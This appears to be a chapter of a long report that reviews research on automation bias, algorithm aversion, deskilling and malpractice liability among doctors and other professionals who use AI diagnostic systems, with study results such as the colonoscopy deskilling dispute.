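A reviewer who pays less attention does little harm as long as the system is right. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when it is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

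| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures don't show how much harm the suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues compared readings of different images rather than readings of the same images with and without suggestions. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate anyway. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the supposed system erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate could also have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a real system,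 so they might follow a real system's rare errors more readily.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the system missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. So a system can also mislead a reader by failing to flag something. The liver radiologist, for example, might look less closely at parts of a scan that the system has not marked. The study was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong.

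Training doctors about AI does not reliably prevent routine agreement with it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice on three of the cases.

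About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped, or by how much.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI system may have copied it or may have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen family doctors in Spain hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only about half, so it was possible to compare how often they made the AI's mistakes with and without seeing its answers.

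When the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. So a good part of the agreement that looks like copying would have happened anyway. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to automation bias, but it was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in matching errors to a 37-point increase.

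Overall, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant, perhaps because they had little to gain from its suggestions and could still be misled by them. That comparison was exploratory. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

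Some of this behaviour may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Machines may differ in that they give advice on every case, so a doctor who would consult a colleague once a week now gets a second opinion hundreds of times.

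*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### When outcomes don't correct the habit

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from seeing an AI system's advice turn out badly. They presented 105 physicians with 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

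The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer for both was 50.

The physicians had seen enough patients to notice the problem. On average, they had treated about 27 patients in the first group and 17 in the second, and roughly 70% of the treated patients in each group had recovered. That was about 19 recoveries in the first group and only 12 in the second, so someone who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would have thought the system was right. The first group had more recoveries because the physicians had followed the system's labels and treated more patients in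 that group.

A second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians again treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and they rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for that group and 47.2 for the other. To discover that the drug didn't work, they needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but on average they left only about six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

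These experiments are weaker evidence about experienced doctors in their own fields. The physicians knew nothing about the disease except what they learned from the labels and outcomes. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the system, so the physicians may have assumed that someone had. Doctors normally have good reason to trust an established classification over the results of 60 patients, so treating more of the first group could have been reasonable deference. The ratings are harder to defend as reasonable deference, because by then the physicians had seen the drug's results for themselves.

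The liver radiologist gets slower and less complete feedback than these physicians did. If even immediate feedback on every patient fails to correct misplaced trust, ordinary experience is unlikely to correct hers.

### The opposite error

Professionals also reject good advice. Algorithm aversion, named by the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* recounts their experiments, in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it continued to do better than the human alternative. But in other experiments, laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

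The best-known medical result comes from a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

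The physicians' median score on these cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a system that did much better than they did.

The physicians may have seen the right answers and rejected them. Sánchez lists this as a possible explanation, along with physicians sticking to their first impressions, but notes that the trial tested neither. Another possibility is that the physicians never saw answers as good as those that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues had refined their instructions to the model in advance, whereas the physicians wrote theirs under time pressure. A physician who asks a model one narrow question may get a correct but unhelpful reply. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors use models than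 of how much a current model would help.

Clearer evidence comes from studies in which everyone saw the system's answer. The lung pathologists described earlier scored six points below the system they were using, and the ear specialists would have done better by always accepting their system's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of error in the same doctors. The researchers gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own.

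The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the model's answers, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The paper's title emphasises false reliance, but the published counts imply that rejecting good advice was the more common problem. Doctors kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were initially wrong and the model was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the model was wrong. The model was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better on average by always accepting its answer.

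A result like this is compatible with careful review. Like the ear specialists, these doctors were more likely to be persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones, but they could not tell right from wrong well enough to beat the model.

A system's output can also have little effect on professionals' decisions outside medicine. In the admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications alongside a score predicting each applicant's chance of admission. The researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the officers saw. The models had similar overall accuracy but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Showing officers a higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

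The experiment shows that a number on the screen does not automatically become the default, so this is not automation bias. It is not clearly algorithm aversion either. The university had introduced the score to help officers decide which files to read first, and had never told them to admit people with high scores. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and school records to consider.

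Use of a system can even decline over time. The same paper describes research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges initially gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores but used the scores less as the years went by. Professionals may gradually use a system less if it keeps recommending things they consider unjust, or if their own mistakes never come to light.

Not every study of real clinics has found signs of uncritical copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which an automated classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. If the physicians had routinely copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, the classifier probably could have. The result does not rule out occasional mistaken deference, which could matter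 a great deal to one patient without changing the overall pattern of the notes.

In Dell'Acqua's model, algorithm aversion is useful because a recruiter who underrates the system checks more candidates, and checking always gives her the right answer. In practice, checking may make a professional more confident in a mistake. The liver radiologist would gain little by distrusting a system that is right in 98% of their disagreements, unless her distrust led her to look for something the system lacked, such as the old scan.

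### What decides which error occurs

Experience protects people against bad advice, but can also make them resist good advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers of brain scans with and without an AI system, which sometimes marked a bulge in a blood vessel where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated only 23% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable when they used the system, compared with 63% without it. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63% either way. However, the study had only three readers at each level of experience, and bad advice still often misled the experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

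This independence had a drawback in Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters. The more experienced recruiters departed from the system's recommendations more often. They did better than less experienced recruiters with the 75% system, but worse with the 85% system and the perfect one. Experience made them less likely to follow the system in general, which helped only when the system made enough mistakes for them to catch.

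Confidence also matters, and how sure someone is about a particular case may matter more than her general attitude to AI. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians who thought the system more reliable, or who liked AI more, were no more likely to follow its labels. The disease was unfamiliar to all of them, so they had little reason to trust their own judgment instead. The score hardly affected the admissions officers, who had thick files and professional views about what makes a good applicant.

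A system can also make a professional more confident in her answer without making her look again or telling her anything new about the case. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said that the system had shown them something they had overlooked. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the system more than their first judgment.

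Time pressure probably encourages agreement, since it leaves less time for checking. Suppose the radiologist normally checks a result if the chance of an error is above 5%. On a busy night, she might check only if it is above 10%, so she would stop checking a system that is wrong 8% of the time. The link between time pressure and agreement is more a plausible inference than an established finding. Veeva's record of the trial of AI-trained physicians lists fatigue and a preference for efficiency over thoroughness as suspected causes of automation bias, but the trial was not designed to isolate them. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant seemed to help less when doctors had seen more patients in the previous two hours, but the effect was not statistically significant. A hurried doctor might also ignore the system and trust her first impression, which could be quicker, since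 consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

The way a system presents its answer can change how readily people accept it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI support, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms. Compared with radiologists who had no support, those who saw a single diagnosis did 5 points better and those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation did 12.2 points better.

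Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses adopted the top one between 63% and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those who saw a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation adopted a wrong one only 25% to 31% of the time. One might expect a list to keep radiologists from settling on one answer too soon, but perhaps it gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

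The headline figure makes the case for step-by-step explanations look stronger than it is. GPT-4's diagnoses were correct 80% of the time when it gave these explanations, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the top item when it gave a list. The explanations still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. But the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong.

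Citations had a stronger effect in the dermatology study. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether the cited sources supported the model's answer, separately from whether the answer was correct.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
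| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The doctors were sensible to pay attention to the citations. When most of the doctors rating a question thought that at least one citation supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But the same habit left them vulnerable when a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to support it, and they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused all of the difference, since doctors already persuaded by an answer might have been more inclined to see support for it.

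Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. A probability could help the liver radiologist decide which results to check again, if the system reports lower probabilities when it is more likely to be wrong. If it reports 99% for its errors too, the number will only encourage her to agree.

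It also matters whether the professional forms a view before seeing the system's. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study and the physicians treating the invented disease had the system's suggestion from the start. Chanda and colleagues' doctors committed to an answer first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. The tasks differed too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of order, but answering first does not always keep doctors from being misled. It can also contribute to the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, if a doctor becomes attached to her diagnosis and looks for reasons to keep it.

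When doctors record an answer before seeing the AI's, any disagreement is at least visible. Without these records, Chanda and colleagues could not have counted how often doctors gave up a right answer. The liver radiologist no longer leaves such a record. If she would have called a spot a cyst and the system labels it cancer, neither she nor the hospital will know that her own reading would have been different.

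## Loss of skill and the dependence that follows

By her sixth year with the system, the radiologist can't confidently tell cysts from tumours when it is offline. She began deferring because the system was usually right. Deferring gave her less practice, which weakened her judgment and gave her even more reason to defer.

### How the loop works

Suppose now that only the radiologist's accuracy changes. The system is still right on 900 of 1,000 spots, and her errors are still independent of the system's.

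| Radiologist's accuracy | Disagreements | Disagreements in which she is right | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 340 | 70 (21%) | 95% |
| 60% | 420 | 60 (14%) | 93% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 90% |

At 50% accuracy, she does no better than a coin toss, since every spot is either a cancer or a cyst. When she disagrees with the system, she is right only one time in ten. Her agreement also adds no information, because the system is right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees.

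As her accuracy falls, she also finds it harder to choose which cases to override. When she is 70% accurate, a sign that justifies overriding has to be about four times as common in the disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. At 50%, it has to be nine times as common. At each stage she would be right to defer more than before, so sound reasoning about individual scans keeps her in the cycle of deferring and losing skill.

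How quickly a professional who defers to an AI becomes dependent on it is determined by how fast her unused skill fades. She might not become dependent at all if she learns from the system's answers, or if other parts of her job exercise the same skill.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the loop mathematically. The model tracks a worker's skill and the share of her tasks that she delegates to an AI system, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Her skill grows through the tasks she does herself and decays through those she delegates. She delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does alone, and less whenever it does worse.

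If a worker delegated a fixed share *p* of her work, her skill would settle at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is how strongly disuse erodes skill. With Δ = 2, the value in most of Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations, a worker who delegates a fifth of her work keeps two-thirds of full skill, and one who delegates half keeps a third. But when the share responds to performance, the worker almost always ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything with her skill at its lowest level, depending on where she starts. Two people who start out almost alike can end up at opposite extremes. Beginners are more likely to end up with low skill, and a more capable AI makes that outcome more likely for everyone.

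Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data and offer it only as a qualitative picture. The high-skill outcome exists because the model lets a person who keeps practising overtake the AI. Under the same rules, a radiologist who could never match the system would always have a reason to delegate a little more, so she would lose her skill no matter how skilled she was at the start.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, calculate that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, and that it hardly recovers afterwards. The 85% figure deserves little trust, because they estimated the speed of forgetting in each professional field from a single measurement. The slow recovery follows largely from their assumption that people with little skill left also relearn slowly.

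### The colonoscopy dispute

The most direct evidence about working professionals comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals routinely count what doctors find. An endoscopist draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

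*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system was on some days and off on others, which allowed a comparison of unassisted procedures before and after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

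But other things changed over those months. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what the doctors found.

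The rate with the system on was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost some of their unaided skill, the system should have made up for at least part of the loss, and perhaps it did. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both rates.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a further objection to *Endoscopist deskilling risk*, arguing that real skill loss would be hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas or advanced adenomas per procedure. Neither result is strong evidence against skill loss. Adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, and the change narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but they were so rare that the data cannot rule out a drop of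 almost half.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the system. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping them. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the system to mark a polyp may still be able to search properly if she makes the effort.

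A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

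| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The apparent improvement among the inexperienced doctors almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start each did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average. All seven had gained months of experience in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

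The result for experienced doctors offers only limited reassurance. AI never helped them find more polyps, so they had little reason to rely on it, which makes them a poor test of the effects of reliance. The data are also compatible with a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a longer period, comparing 4,712 procedures over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched patients examined with AI to patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the 53 doctors did better with AI, and that in rooms without it, those who had started with high detection rates kept improving while the others showed no significant change.

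The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so AI could have slowed their progress without causing a visible decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the findings but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners.

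Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interpret the same data more pessimistically. Doctors found fewer large adenomas and fewer cancers in the rooms with AI, and Henry and East suspect that the system distracted the doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 72 high-grade adenomas and 16 cancers with AI, compared with 79 and 31 without it.

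Since each group had 2,356 patients, the adenoma counts are nearly equal. The percentages in the reply, 3.0% and 4.6%, look further apart, apparently because they are shares of the growths found rather than of patients. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The Japanese team replies that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, too large for AI to have made much difference, and that the patients probably differed in some way the matching had not accounted for. Either way, this part of the dispute concerns how well doctors work with AI switched on and provides little evidence about what they can do alone.

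The three studies answer somewhat different questions.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked unassisted | On days without AI, while using it on other days | After they had stopped using AI | In rooms without AI, while using it in other rooms |
| Unassisted detection | Fell by 6 points | No significant change | Maintained over three years |
| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed | AI did not help the experienced doctors | No comparison group of doctors who never used AI |

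Designs like the Polish one are most relevant to a hospital worried about a sudden outage, because an outage affects doctors who are used to having the system. The Norwegian design is better for testing whether skill returns. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect is real but fades once doctors go back to working alone.

None of these doctors were in the position of the radiologist in the sixth year. In Poland and Japan, they still did about half of the studied procedures without AI, and in Norway they each used it for between 69 and 312 procedures. Even with the system on, they steered the camera and looked at the bowel themselves. The evidence is too mixed to show that a few months of AI use damages experts' skills, and it has almost no bearing on experts who give up the task for years.

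### Trainees who never gain the skill

A trainee who joins the radiologist's department in its third year with the system may never become good at the task. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for this problem and keeps "deskilling" for experts who get worse. A hospital can measure an expert's decline against her earlier record, and she may recover with practice. The trainee has no such record, so nobody may notice what she can't do.

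Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They had to write code with Trio, a software library that was new to them, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the code. In a quiz soon afterwards, without AI, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill engineers need when they check an AI's work. The assisted engineers finished the coding only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

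The 12 engineers who had AI write or fix the code for them averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while groups who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, though, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked for more explanations. The trial also tested only what people remembered within minutes, and it shows a failure to learn something new rather than the loss of an old skill.

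Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

| Experiment | Correct after AI help | Correct with no earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped with no earlier AI help |
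|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had got their answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points but remained significant, while the difference in skipped problems was not significant.

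The experiments suggest that people make less effort after a spell of instant answers, not that they lose the skill, since nobody forgets how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues think that unaided work starts to feel slow and tiring, which makes people more inclined to ask the AI again. A radiologist may therefore stop reading scans herself because it has become tedious, well before she has lost the ability. However, the group without AI had just solved a run of similar problems unaided, so part of its advantage was probably practice. Participants also lost no money by giving up, whereas a radiologist has a patient to think about.

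Other trials found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those given access to an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who weren't, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial with high-school mathematics students in which unrestricted AI help improved practice work but lowered later unaided scores. A version that guided students through the problems largely avoided the harm.

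How a system helps may explain some of these differences. When a colonoscopy system marks a growth that a trainee has overlooked, she sees at once what she missed and where. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies, though its sample of six endoscopists is too small to prove much. A liver system that supplies only the label "cancer" gives a trainee much less to learn from.

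A supervisor who looks only at assisted work can miss a trainee's lack of skill. If she always signs the system's answer, her reports will be as accurate as the system's, however little she has learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles solved them faster with it than they later could alone, while those who never asked kept getting faster. People chose whether to ask, so AI may not have caused the whole difference between the groups.

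### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airlines have faced this problem for longer, because autopilots took over most of the flying long before AI could read scans. According to Park and colleagues, airline pilots may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. They describe simulator studies by Casner and Schooler in which pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skills but often struggled with the mental tasks of flying. Between 38% and 44% failed basic tests of keeping track of the aircraft's situation.

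A pilot who fails a test may have lost very little skill, so Park and colleagues oversimplify when they treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of ability because the pilots had once mastered these tasks. A single round of testing also doesn't show how well the same pilots would have done with less automation. The evidence on hand-flying is mixed too. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

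If Casner and Schooler are right, however, the comparison with pilots suggests that the radiologist's skill is at risk. Telling a cyst from a tumour is more like keeping track of an aircraft than moving its controls. She also lacks the practice pilots get from flying by hand for a few minutes on most flights, since by her sixth year she has stopped reading the scans.

### Is dependence harmless if the system is better?

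Perhaps this loss of skill doesn't matter. If the radiologist defers on every spot, her patients get 900 correct answers per 1,000 whether she would be right 70% or 50% of the time on her own. Most people can no longer do long division quickly, and this does them no harm as long as they have a calculator. She could spend the time on patients instead of maintaining a skill that the system has made redundant.

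Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that responds to the Polish study and shares its title. They call the process "skill reallocation". An endoscopist with a reliable AI system might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

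Brief outages do little to weaken the case for deferring to the system. If the system is down for 10 spots in every 1,000, a radiologist whose accuracy has fallen from 70% to 50% will get about two more of them wrong. It would have to be down for half of all spots before her patients were worse off than if the hospital had never bought it and she had stayed at 70%. Many scans can also wait until the system comes back, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't. Radiologists at other hospitals may also lose the system at the same time if their hospitals use the same supplier.

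A permanent withdrawal would do more harm. The supplier might go bankrupt or drop the product, or a regulator might ban it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a reprint of a June 2026 article from *Nature*, describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A hospital in that position would get about 500 correct answers per 1,000 until it found a replacement or retrained its staff, compared with 700 before it bought the system. Its supplier could also raise the price, knowing that the hospital had no good alternative.

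The argument is weaker when a system keeps running but gets worse. A new scanner, a faulty update or a different mix of patients could lower its accuracy without producing an error message. A radiologist who still reads scans and records her own answers would have some chance of noticing, because she would disagree with the system more often.

| System's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 with a radiologist who is right 70% of the time | Disagreements per 1,000 with one who is right 50% of the time |
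|---|---|---|
| 90% | 340 | 500 |
| 80% | 380 | 500 |
| 60% | 460 | 500 |

If a radiologist has lost her skill and her yes-or-no readings are no better than chance, she will disagree with the AI system about half the time, regardless of the system's accuracy. Her disagreements therefore can't help her tell whether the system is performing badly. She would keep deferring to it even if it were right only 60% of the time, although she was once more accurate than that.

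A hospital can get the warning without her by comparing the system's answers with laboratory results, and if it does so promptly, her dependence matters much less. But the laboratory tests only what surgeons remove, so the hospital would be slow to learn from those results that the system had begun to mistake tumours for cysts.

New kinds of case create a similar difficulty. Suppose a new cancer drug makes some shrinking tumours look like cysts. A skilled radiologist might spot the pattern after a few puzzling patients, but one who had stopped reading scans would have little chance. Developers would also need people who could label the new images correctly before retraining the system. Where no laboratory test can settle the answer, as with the chest X-rays that a panel of radiologists judged, professional skill is the standard for judging the system. If professionals lose that skill, nobody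 can confirm that the system is still better than they used to be.

Dependence is easiest to defend when the task is stable, the work can wait, and someone outside the department soon learns the right answer. A hospital could reasonably let its radiologists forget how to measure the width of a spot. It would lose much more if they forgot how to recognise a cancer, and the loss would grow as staff left. Experienced radiologists who are out of practice might recover much of their skill if they had to read scans alone again. But once they retire, a hospital whose trainees learned only to follow the system has nobody left to teach those trainees to read scans themselves.

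## How liability and oversight rules affect deference

A radiologist who has kept her skill may still defer to an AI system because of legal risk, regardless of which of them is right. If she overrides the system and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer can ask her in court why she ignored a warning.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to prove negligence, not just a bad result. The patient must show that the doctor's work fell below the standard of care (the care a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have given) and that this caused the injury. A radiologist isn't negligent for misreading a spot that most competent colleagues would also have misread.

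Courts differ on how far doctors' customary practice sets the standard of care. In England, a doctor can defend herself by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, provided that opinion withstands logical scrutiny (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). American courts used to give custom similar weight, but courts in a growing number of states now ask only what was reasonable. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, traces this approach to a 1932 ruling that a tugboat's owners were negligent because their boat had no working radio to receive storm warnings. Coastal carriers had no general custom of carrying a radio, but the judge held that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

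A later American test compares the cost of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent. Suppose the liver system costs $50 per scan and a wrong answer does $20,000 of harm. If a radiologist is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, relying on the system instead prevents an average of one error in every five scans, or $4,000 of harm per scan. A hospital that refused to spend the $50 would struggle to defend itself.

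### Four outcomes and two possible lawsuits

When the radiologist and the system disagree, her legal position depends on what she does and on who turns out to be right.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | No misdiagnosis, so no claim | The patient may sue, and she can cite the system's record |
| She overrides it | The patient may sue and can cite the warning she rejected | No misdiagnosis, so no claim |

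Malpractice law deals only with cases in which a patient is harmed, either because a physician followed an AI system's wrong advice or because she overrode its correct advice. If she saves a patient from an unnecessary operation by overriding the system, that does not reduce her liability for a later mistake.

Following the system doesn't fully protect a doctor from liability. Froomkin and colleagues think she could be negligent if she acted on a ludicrous diagnosis, such as a gallbladder labelled as a tumour, however good the system's record was. Berz adds that she may be liable if she uses a system outside its intended scope or fails to investigate when other evidence contradicts the system. But in an ordinary disagreement, Froomkin and colleagues believe a doctor who overrides a system with a significantly better record takes "a terrible malpractice risk".

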